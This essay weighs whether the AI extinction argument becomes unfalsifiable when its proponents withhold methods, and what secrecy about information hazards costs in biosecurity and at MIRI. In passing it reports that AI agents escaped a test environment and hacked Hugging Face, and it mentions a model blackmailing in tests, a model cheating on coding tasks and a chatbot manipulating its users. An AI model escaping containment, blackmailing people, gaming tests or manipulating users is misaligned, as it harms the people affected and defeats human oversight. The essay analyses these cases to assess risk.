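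An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, then those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, which might mean that people respond more to a definite danger, though wars in the news could also explain it. The experiment only compared messages with each other, so someone who preferred a message about jobs could still have found one about extinction convincing.

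Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the films that raised public concern about an issue. They suggest it worked because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and many viewers remembered the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so people writing scenarios about it have much less to build on.

Describing a real incident may help convince people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on tests held in July and August 2026, in which groups of American men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. The first round's script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the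 warnings with an account of how AI agents made by OpenAI had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

They also began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. In this case the comparison with science fiction did not stop the message from working, perhaps because the script had already admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Engagious tested only a few small groups and changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not be the only reason the message worked. But the story that won people over was about an AI escaping human control, and it did so without describing a way of killing anyone.

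## Does leaving out the method make the extinction argument unfalsifiable?

A campaigner who describes an AI escaping human control, without saying how it would then kill people, gives a sceptic little to attack. Critics often call the resulting argument unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against it. If they are right, caution about information hazards has a serious drawback, because withholding methods to protect the public would also shield a bad argument from criticism.

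Critics who call the extinction argument unfalsifiable make three different complaints. Some object that nobody names a method, some that the argument makes no predictions about current AI systems, and some that it gives no date. Answering one of these complaints does little to answer the others. For example, naming a weapon wouldn't help predict how today's chatbots should behave if the argument is correct, and giving a date wouldn't explain how people would die.

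### Who makes which complaint

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says the argument about methods goes in circles. Somebody asks how exactly AI would kill us and hears that it doesn't matter, since you don't need to know Magnus Carlsen's moves to be sure he would beat you at chess. If a sceptic finds a fault in a suggested scenario, such as nanobots, the reply is that they have missed the point. The writer wants scenarios because people can't do much about an unspecified catastrophe, but could start working to prevent bioweapons, starvation or missile launches if those were the most likely ways for everyone to die.

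*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports a more abstract version of the complaint, in which a critic named Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define something" that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. A fairly good answer is that people can define a thing by what it does before they know how it would work, as Leonardo da Vinci could with a flying machine. But defining superintelligence only settles what the word means, and Fearon could still ask why he should expect a superintelligence to kill him.

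The complaint about predictions comes mainly from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and say their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They hardly discuss weapons, and they say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory about what current training methods do to an AI is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

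The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a similar complaint in harsher terms. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning as a list of premises, one of which is that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation. Another is that the extinction argument contradicts itself, because it describes AI systems as capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule would derail them. If the argument did contradict itself, people could reject it without testing it. But MIRI worries about a system that understands what people want and pursues something else, which is not a contradiction.

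Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure about timing but insist that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". No number of uneventful years can disprove a prediction with no deadline. Shortly before their book came out in 2025, MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. If nobody has built it by about 2045, MIRI will have been somewhat wrong about the timing. But the claim in the book's title is only about what happens if anyone builds it, so it can't be disproved if nobody does.

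### Ruling out methods one at a time

A single working example would confirm the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone by some method. Ruling out examples doesn't refute it, because there may be another that nobody has thought of. When titotal criticised Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, he removed one candidate but didn't refute the general claim, as he said himself. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND started from the opposite claim, which one convincing scenario would refute, so they at least knew what to look for.

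People believe many claims that they can't refute by checking one place at a time. If a programmer says there is a bug somewhere in a large program, finding none on the first page doesn't prove her wrong. We believe her because large programs have nearly always had bugs. This kind of claim is acceptable, but we need a reason to believe it beyond the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

A sceptic can also defeat such a claim with a general argument. Physicists reject every perpetual motion machine without inspecting each design, because any such machine would have to create energy from nothing. To refute the extinction argument in this way, a sceptic would have to show that every method needs something an AI could not get. RAND's point about isolated communities is an attempt at this, since any method has to reach the last few thousand people. It is not a proof, because an AI that already ruled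 the world could take as long as it liked to find them. But the point applies to every weapon, including ones that nobody has invented, and stating it does not help an attacker.

Nielsen's persuasion paradox means that supporters who withhold methods give up the easiest way to prove that AI could kill humanity. Critics don't lose an easy way to disprove the claim, because they never had one.

### Testing the theory on today's models

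Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very unlike ours. Because this is partly a claim about current methods, existing models should provide some evidence. The online material for their book lists six kinds of incident that they think fit a theory of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests, cheating on coding tasks by another Claude model, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion.

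Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. S.K. disagrees in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, an almost line-by-line reply. S.K.'s examples include GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got its users to post messages about it online. That is hard to describe as an ordinary human drive. S.K. adds that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by plotting to kill everyone.

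Neither side said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so each can cite almost any incident as support. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "alien" was a distraction, arguing that a single human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster because his preferences would differ from other people's. This version of the argument is easier to defend but harder to test, since it requires only that an AI's goals differ from ours in some way that matters.

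One difficulty for the essay is its claim that the theory "would most naturally predict" AI systems plotting against us, and that we rarely if ever see this. If so, the theory has made a failed prediction about present systems, which would make it false, not unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues would answer that Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to accept the failure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is poor evidence about the motives of a model that developers have repeatedly trained to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

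I think the comparison is less damaging than it looks. We trust the colleague because we have long experience of colleagues. If the company had fired everyone who didn't bring cookies, we would learn much less about her generosity from the cookies, and a chatbot is in a similar position. We still wouldn't conclude that she was a poisoner. Yudkowsky and Soares may discount chatbots' friendliness, but then they should discount the bad behaviour too, since a model that learned from human writing can play a villain as easily as a friend. Anthropic itself attributed the blackmail to its model falling back on what it had read about AI.

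The essay's strongest point is that Yudkowsky and Soares have said their theory was compatible with each new piece of evidence. They were writing about alignment long before language models, and according to Barnett and colleagues they foresaw neither these models nor how easily developers would make them friendly. S.K. unintentionally provides another example by quoting Yudkowsky's remark that companies may get a handle on AI-induced psychosis with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". On this view, the theory is supported if the problem persists, and if the problem goes away, the companies have only hidden it. He may be right about patches, but anyone who says this should also say what a real solution would look like. One reasonable answer is good behaviour that continues in situations very different from any the developers had trained for.

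Another reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that logical arguments count as evidence too. The reader argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers do produce it in weaker systems, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Both points are fair. But what training does to a neural network is a factual question, and a long argument that starts from a wrong answer to it will also be wrong.

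### Barnett's exchange with Kokotajlo

Barnett had made this complaint before, in a reply to MIRI on LessWrong. He understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development, while his own figure was below 20 per cent. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. He thought anyone whose model of the world justified such confidence should be able to use it to predict earlier events.

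Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that his views on AGI were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. Barnett's complaint was therefore partly about how MIRI presents its theory, since Kokotajlo had drawn testable predictions from a similar one.

After discussing it with Barnett in person, Kokotajlo argued that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, in which case the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If the theory that AI will kill everyone and the theory that it won't both predict much the same world until it is too late to act, nothing we see before then can favour either. Someone who believes the optimistic theory must then have another reason, such as thinking extinction very unlikely from the start.

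For example, someone who gives the extinction theory a 20 per cent chance should stay at 20 per cent after observing something that both theories made equally likely. If the extinction theory had given that observation an 80 per cent chance and the rival only 40 per cent, she should move to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or about 33 per cent.

Another participant objected that falsifiability isn't symmetric. If Jesus came tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he won't come again, but if he didn't, that wouldn't refute the claim that he will. Kokotajlo replied that a believer must give some chance to his coming tomorrow, so each day he doesn't come is slight evidence against the belief. If she starts out 50 per cent confident in the belief, and thinks that if it is true he has a 5 per cent chance of coming each year, then after twenty years without him her confidence should fall to about 26 per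 cent.

Kokotajlo is right about how evidence works, but believers can avoid losing confidence by refusing to give a figure for any particular year. His answer to the complaint about missing dates therefore works only for people who are willing to commit to such figures. He accepted something similar about judging people. He wrote that fortune-tellers avoid predictions that might set them apart from everyone else, while good forecasters look for such predictions and bet on them. He thought MIRI did better at this than the average intellectual, but worse than some other people who worry about AI. That is a reason to put less trust in MIRI's confidence, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

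### Testable in principle, but not safely

The extinction argument is falsifiable in principle, because we could build a superintelligence and see whether it kills everyone. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should run this test without already being confident that it would not. They add that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if the danger is real.

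They looked for a safer test in formal models, which are simplified worlds that researchers can analyse mathematically. Their hypothesis is that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. This is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and ask only what a model would need to contain to be useful for evaluating it.

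A model that could test the extinction argument can't use concepts such as "human" and "harm" as ready-made labels, because part of the worry is that we can't define them properly. The AI in the model must be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings and get around its restrictions, for example by copying itself or acting through other people. One possible outcome must represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in a racing game doesn't count, and neither does a perfect simulation of the world with no people in it. A rigorous proof would also require experts to work out the best strategy in the model, which they can do for toy problems and some kinds of poker, but not for anything resembling the real world.

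Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse, so Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to show whether the danger is real. Results from simple models are therefore weak evidence, whether reassuring or alarming.

bgarfinkel, the forum name of the researcher Ben Garfinkel, noticed that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable, on first hearing of such a risk, to give it something like a 10 per cent chance. Someone who does that should expect, if she could ever settle the question completely, a 90 per cent chance of finding that there was nothing to worry about. Risks that people can study will mostly drop off the list, and those that nobody can study will stay at 10 per cent. AI may rank so high partly for this reason. That doesn't make the 10 per cent unreasonable,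 but the fact that experts are still worried does not mean that the argument has passed a test.

Bets are another common way to make people commit to a prediction, but nobody could collect on a bet about extinction. In the forum comments on the Mechanize essay, two readers discussed a bet meant to get around this. The doubter would pay $1,000 upfront, and if AI hadn't transformed the world by the end of 2034, the other would pay back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global share prices. The worried reader should accept only if he thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance of a transformation by then. The discussion stopped before they reached an agreement. Even if they do agree, we would learn little about extinction from the bet, because the worried reader expected money to lose its value either because everyone was dead or because AI had made everything abundant.

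### Predicting the result without the route

Yudkowsky and Soares's main defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, which they illustrate with the chess engine Stockfish. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on their book's website, they say that many paths can lead to the same place, even if each is unlikely. Quirk quotes the book's lottery ticket example in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict which numbers you will choose or which will come up, but it is easy to predict that you will lose.

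Barnett called this defence a cop-out that reversed the usual pattern in forecasting. He dismissed it too quickly, because some outcomes are clearly easier to predict than the details of how or when they happen. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted in the same discussion that chemists can often predict where a reaction will settle even when they can't follow the steps in between, but he asked why AI should be a case of this kind.

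The lottery has known odds, and physicists have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms. In both cases people know something about how the possible paths are distributed, as well as knowing that there are many. For superintelligence, we have no law that tells us where the paths end. We also have no record of past outcomes, so the comparison with Stockfish fails on that point.

History is the nearest substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns, or a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. These examples show how badly the weaker side can lose, but the Aztecs have living descendants, as do most conquered peoples, so history supports a prediction of defeat much better than one of extinction. For extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on the argument that an AI would have no use for us, which is about its goals rather than its strength.

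Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve examples. Some concern the past, such as the prediction in 1975 that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. About half are steps in the extinction argument itself, including that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and that it would leave no survivors. In one example, the easy call would have been wrong, because Vesna Vulović survived a plane crash in 1972. Yudkowsky and Soares include her as a reason for hope, but the list doesn't show how often easy calls come true, since they chose the examples with hindsight. A better test would collect predictions that people called obvious at the time and count how many were right.

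People who can predict an outcome can usually predict some of what will happen before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, and a climate scientist with a forecast for 2100 also has one for 2040. By the same reasoning, someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat us should expect weaker systems to get steadily better at getting round obstacles that people put in their way. We can check that without knowing what method a superintelligence would use.

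Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would want to, and thinks nobody should build one whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. A case for caution therefore doesn't require extinction to be an easy call. Yudkowsky's argument depends on that much more. According to Kraus, he told a journalist that the journalist's own chance of being killed by AI was 99.5 per cent.

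### Ten routes at 5 per cent

Supporters often add that an AI needs only one method to work. Suppose there are ten methods of causing extinction, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, and that the failure of one doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, even though a sceptic could fairly call each one unlikely.

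But the routes to extinction aren't independent. All of them require an AI that is willing to kill everyone, for example, and most require one that can act for a long time without people stopping it. If a shared premise is false, every route that depends on it fails. In the table below, each route still has a 5 per cent chance on its own, but the routes depend more and more on one shared premise. The numbers are only illustrative.

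| Chance that the shared premise is true | Chance of each route if it is true | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The total cannot exceed the chance that the shared premise is true. In the last row, nine of the ten routes add nothing to the total, and another hundred would not raise it.

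Kovarik and colleagues set out the extinction argument in a similar form. Three of its steps must all be true: we will specify our goals imperfectly, an AI with imperfect goals will have reason to disrupt its surroundings, and extreme disruption will kill us. The AI then needs only one of four ways round its restrictions. If each of the three steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 51 per cent. If the four ways round the restrictions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, the whole argument would have a 48 per cent chance of holding. Eight such ways would raise that only to 51 per cent.

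The number of routes to extinction is therefore a good answer to someone who accepts that a hostile superintelligence will exist but doubts that it could find a method. It would not persuade someone like Thorstad, who doubts that the AI would be hostile enough to try.

### Evidence that doesn't involve a weapon

Shared premises are also the best things to test, because evidence about any of them affects many routes at once and researchers can look for it without describing an attack. Kraus suggests several ways to make a takeover harder, such as better security at AI companies and cheap models that read other systems' messages for signs of malice. People can measure how well these work.

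| What many routes need | Evidence that would strengthen the argument | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that depart from what developers intended | Good behaviour breaks down in unfamiliar situations | It holds up in situations far from the training |
| Getting round restrictions | Escapes continue after developers fix the known weaknesses | Escapes become rarer as systems become more capable |
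| Hiding plans from people | Monitors miss deception that testers have planted | Monitors catch it reliably, even in stronger models |
| Acting for long periods without human help | AI systems finish long practical projects alone | They keep needing people to rescue them |
| Inventing new technology quickly | AI greatly shortens harmless laboratory research | Physical experiments remain just as slow |

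Some evidence from 2026 supports each side. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that language models had become dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. The Hugging Face hack has since made it harder to claim that control simply improves with each generation. It is direct evidence that AI agents can get round restrictions, but not that they wanted to hurt anyone. Barnett and colleagues had also predicted a period in which AI could resist control in some circumstances and people would notice and correct problems. If they are right, such incidents should become rarer as developers learn from this one.

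This year's experiments on AI goals somewhat favour the optimists. Tice and colleagues and Anthropic each found that training on examples of good behaviour also improved behaviour in situations the examples had not covered. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this will hold for a superintelligence, and neither team could test an AI capable of defeating its testers.

Some evidence is also harder to interpret than the table implies. An AI that was biding its time would behave well, so a year without incidents should reassure us less than a year with many incidents should worry us. The planted tests are more useful because the testers know what the monitors should have found.

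## What does secrecy cost people trying to estimate the risk?

Sometimes the evidence a sceptic wants may exist, but people who say they have it won't share it. The best-documented cases come from biosecurity, where researchers have argued about information hazards for years. These cases matter for AI too, because a pandemic is the route to extinction that Vermeer and his RAND colleagues thought plausible.

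### A critic who could not find out what the threat was

Thorstad, who doubts that an AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe, has also written a series of blog posts arguing that effective altruists, many of whom work on preventing extinction, exaggerate the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. He opened the part on biology in 2023 by complaining that when he asked high-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, what exactly the threat was, they said the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for independent evaluation, and they refused. According to Thorstad, one of them understood why he couldn't believe claims that nobody would argue for in detail, and accepted his disbelief.

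We have only Thorstad's account of this, and he names nobody. There are reasons to keep such a secret from a government. One participant in a forum discussion had heard that many states began biological weapons programmes because they learned that other states thought the weapons were powerful. Bakerlee and Alexanian warn that vetting people for trustworthiness is very hard, citing, among others, Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. But the CIA presumably vets its staff more thoroughly than a network of charities and researchers does, and people in that network already knew the secret. If it is unsafe to tell anyone outside the network, its members' claims can never be independently checked.

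Because of secrecy, Thorstad had to argue without knowing the full case he was arguing against. He first collected reasons why many experts on biosecurity and public health doubt that the existential risk from engineered pandemics is high, then looked at whether the published arguments could overcome those doubts. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the case made by Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts that risk at one in 30 by 2100. Ord describes laboratory leaks, the 9,000 scientists of the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of do-it-yourself biology. Thorstad thinks that sceptics already accept most of these facts, and that the facts come nowhere near supporting such a high number. When Ord ends one passage by asking what will happen once the people able to create a pandemic include members of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, Thorstad replies that questions are not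 arguments.

Readers found weaknesses in Thorstad's own case. One pointed out that the biology of 2085 may be far more dangerous than today's, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. Another, who generally admired his work, said he had cited only a few groups of researchers to show that most experts were deeply sceptical. Thorstad can answer these objections or change his mind, but he can't do the same with arguments that people kept from him. Even if his review shows that the public case for one in 30 is weak, it can't show whether a private case exists or is any stronger.

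### Newcomers who take the threat on trust

Secrecy also affects junior people in the field, who may have to accept their seniors' conclusions without hearing the reasons. Nadia Montazeri, a biosecurity researcher, describes this in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Senior people disagree about what counts as an information hazard, so juniors can't easily learn what they may discuss. Correcting them may require explaining what makes an idea dangerous, which spreads the idea further. Montazeri adds that Open Philanthropy, the funder on which most of this community depended, was especially cautious and its staff had very little time for private conversations. A researcher who read her draft said that some juniors had come to treat a few approved projects as "gospel" and kept asking whether he was going to work on protective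 equipment or on ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs.

One of those projects is to stockpile powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask or hood and cost at least $500 each. Montazeri calculates that buying them for 1 per cent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion, excluding storage. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year. Whether that is a good use of money depends on the likelihood of a pandemic that would defeat cheaper masks, which is the sort of thing people in the field were reluctant to discuss. Montazeri had begun working on protective equipment herself "by deference", and wondered whether she had been unlucky in her choice.

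People who won't defer to specialists may turn to other causes. A local organiser said that biologists and engineers in his group often did so after concluding that biological risks weren't existential. Neither he nor they had seen the threats that worried specialists, so he couldn't tell them whether they were wrong. He feared that the field was losing good people and getting too little attention. Thorstad suspects that it gets too much. Secrecy makes either error hard to correct.

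Secrecy can also discourage people from working on the most dangerous problems. Another reader, who works on ultraviolet light, had avoided technologies with more potential for misuse, although work on them might have done more good. He was unsure how to share only part of his results, and thought that junior researchers who can't publish their work have little to show employers.

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for *Anonymous answers* and published the views of eleven. One found it surprisingly difficult to define the problem when entering the field, because people would not say what it was. Another said that a small number of people had used information hazards to gain a great deal of influence. He said that when they reasoned about subjects he knew well enough to judge, they made too many mistakes to deserve that kind of trust, and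 he suspected that their secret threat models also contained severe mistakes. Because he spoke anonymously, readers can't check his claim.

The most concrete harm from secrecy in these interviews involves companies that make DNA to order. Their staff have to judge whether a customer's sequence could help someone build a weapon, and they can ask the government which sequences are dangerous. According to one expert, the government tells them only some of the sequences it worries about because it fears creating an information hazard, so people whose job is to stop attackers aren't told about the rest.

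People also stay silent for reasons other than information hazards. A grantmaker who replied to Montazeri said that his organisation could be much more open if it overcame ordinary obstacles, such as the time it takes to write things up, its relationships with donors and its public image. One of 80,000 Hours' experts thought that people usually avoid accusing countries of having weapons programmes because they want to work with those countries later, not because the accusation is an information hazard. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular silence.

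Critics of secrecy can also repeat claims that nobody has checked. Montazeri's post quoted a mentor who said that advocates who couldn't disclose their reasoning were causing a backlash against effective altruists in biosecurity, and Thorstad quoted the post. When a later reader asked for examples, Alexanian offered a few published criticisms but said she would call them suspicion or criticism rather than a backlash. The reader looked at one and thought it was mainly about how much unlikely disasters should matter, not about secrecy.

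### Forecasts without reasons

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get people who disagreed about extinction to explain their views. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records of short-range prediction, and 80 experts. They made individual forecasts and wrote out their reasons, then worked in teams, tried to persuade each other and summarised the best arguments on a shared page.

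Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the XPT organisers worried that discussing the worst pathogen questions and writing down reasons might create information hazards. So they asked for those forecasts in surveys before and after the tournament and did not collect explanations. Participants could still debate milder questions about disease, such as whether a pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years.

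The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The AI figures come from the institute's main report, and the experts in each row specialize in that row's subject. A catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Written reasons |
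|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | Yes |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% | No |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% | No |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | Yes |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% | No |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% | No |

These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of debate. Nobody debated extinction from an engineered pathogen, and the experts' estimate of that risk is a hundred times the superforecasters'. They did debate extinction from AI, and there the experts' estimate is only eight times as high. But for catastrophes the gap is wider for AI, at nearly six times, than for engineered pathogens, at nearly four. The two subjects also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to mean much.

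*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the questions the organisers allowed them to debate, superforecasters and experts did not materially move each other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. If months of debate about AI changed few minds, debate about pathogens might not have changed many either. Yet even without that debate, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Debating the milder questions may have caused these changes, or people may have just thought longer. Only seven of the 14 biosecurity experts completed the second survey, although Williams notes that the same changes appear among those who answered both. To measure the effect of the restriction,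 the organisers would have needed to let some teams debate these questions and not others.

The harm from not having the forecasters' arguments is easier to see. Superforecasters expected more attacks with biological weapons that kill over 100,000 people by 2050 than the experts did, whose median forecast was zero for both state and non-state attackers. Yet the experts thought extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times more likely than the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their forecasts on the two questions, or that the experts had in mind a route the tournament did not ask about, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. The experts could also have expected the danger to come after 2050. A few sentences of explanation from each expert would probably have settled the matter. Without them, nobody can tell whether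 these forecasts support the fear that AI would use a pandemic or have nothing to do with it.

Readers can't rely on the forecasters' records either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. The experts may not represent their field, since the institute recruited partly through groups concerned with extinction. Readers therefore most needed the forecasters' reasons on the questions where they didn't get them.

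### MIRI's closed research

A research group that keeps its work secret may not find out that it is on the wrong track. In November 2018 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, announced that the institute would keep most of its new results internal unless it decided to release them. He worried that work meant to make AI safer could also help people build powerful AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to focus on making progress without having to explain themselves to outsiders. He accepted that MIRI would get less feedback and that donors would find it harder to judge the work.

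Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, wrote in 2021 that the secrecy began before the announcement and also applied inside the organisation. By her account, managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to ask an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also disagreed with her colleagues about how soon AI would match people. She wrote that they tried hard to convince her that it would be soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Other people who knew MIRI disputed parts of her account.

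At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI was candid about this, and plenty of open research fails too. But outsiders hadn't seen the research, so they couldn't have warned MIRI earlier and can't learn much from its failure. Yudkowsky did publish his nanotechnology example, so titotal could examine it and point out its faults.

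### How much silence should count

Secrecy changes what a listener can learn when nobody names a method. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that some method exists which an AI could use to kill everyone and which a well-informed person could describe today. In a field where people talk freely, she might expect a 60 per cent chance of hearing a convincing description if there is such a method. If there isn't, she might still have a 10 per cent chance of hearing a bad one that fools her. She asks around and hears nothing convincing. The chance of this was 40 per cent if the method exists and 90 per cent if it doesn't, so her estimate should fall to

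*0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.10, or 10 per cent.*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI could kill humanity by some particular method. If everyone in the field has agreed never to describe such a method, she will hear nothing whether or not one exists, so her estimate stays at 20 per cent. Without that agreement, the silence would have been some evidence against the claim. A supporter who says that nobody names a method because it is too dangerous has explained the silence, but hasn't given her a reason to raise her estimate.

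Now suppose one person tells her, "I know of a method, but I can't say what it is." How much this should change her estimate depends on how often the speaker would say it if no such method existed. The table below assumes that each speaker would say it half the time if the method did exist.

| Speaker | Chance of saying it if no method exists | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Would say it just as often either way | 50% | 20% |
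| Often mistaken | 25% | 33% |
| Rarely mistaken | 5% | 71% |

A listener can estimate the middle column only from the speaker's record on claims that others could check. The expert who told 80,000 Hours that influential insiders made too many mistakes was judging them this way, on subjects where he had enough information. If Yudkowsky had said only that he knew of a method, without giving his nanotechnology example, his listeners would never have learned that he couldn't support the details. People who always keep their methods secret never build a record that would give listeners reason to believe them.

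Deference among insiders makes this worse. If three insiders who are often mistaken each reach the same conclusion independently, the listener should raise her estimate from 20 to about 67 per cent. If two of them believe it only because the third told them, she should raise it only to about 33. She can't tell these cases apart when the insiders can't discuss their reasons.

### What defenders of secrecy say

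Bakerlee and Alexanian agree that caution is "awful" for people's ability to work out what is true, and they think even the best possible compromise would probably be frustrating. They defend caution because open discussion can do harm that nobody can undo. If 24 people each discover a secret and keep quiet, the 25th can still publish it. They also doubt that the information will come out soon anyway, since an idea that seems obvious in hindsight can take years for someone else to find. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and when Thomas Huxley heard the idea, he called himself stupid for not having thought of it.

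One of 80,000 Hours' experts goes further, worrying that even acknowledging some kinds of harm as possible could inspire attackers. He tries to tell only the people who need to know, and doesn't want biosecurity to become a popular movement. This policy would suit campaigners against AI extinction poorly, because they need a popular movement to get the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

Another expert thinks that secrecy can encourage attackers, because exciting stories go uncorrected. Someone may hear that a person could build a weapon in a garage in two months and find the idea attractive, when it would actually take years, cost a great deal and probably end in arrest. On this view, describing the difficulties would put people off. It would also give critics like Thorstad something to examine. But a detailed list of obstacles can show an attacker which problems to solve. A forum reader made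 this complaint about a post on engineered pandemics that described obstacles and ways around them. A writer could safely say that the work takes specialists years, but it would be unwise to say which step they usually fail at.

Defenders can also argue that most decisions don't need the dangerous details. Bakerlee and Alexanian say they based their own priorities mostly on past weapons programmes and published research, and would bet that such decisions rarely depend on exactly how a speculative future weapon would work. A group could use their imaginary virus as a stand-in, supposing that it spreads as easily as measles and is contagious for six months before symptoms appear. From that, Montazeri could work out a good deal about which masks people would need, and how many.

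She couldn't use a stand-in to estimate how likely such a virus is, which Thorstad also wanted to know. A stand-in can show what would happen if an attacker succeeded, but the dispute over whether the risk is one in 30 or far lower is mostly about whether anyone could succeed.

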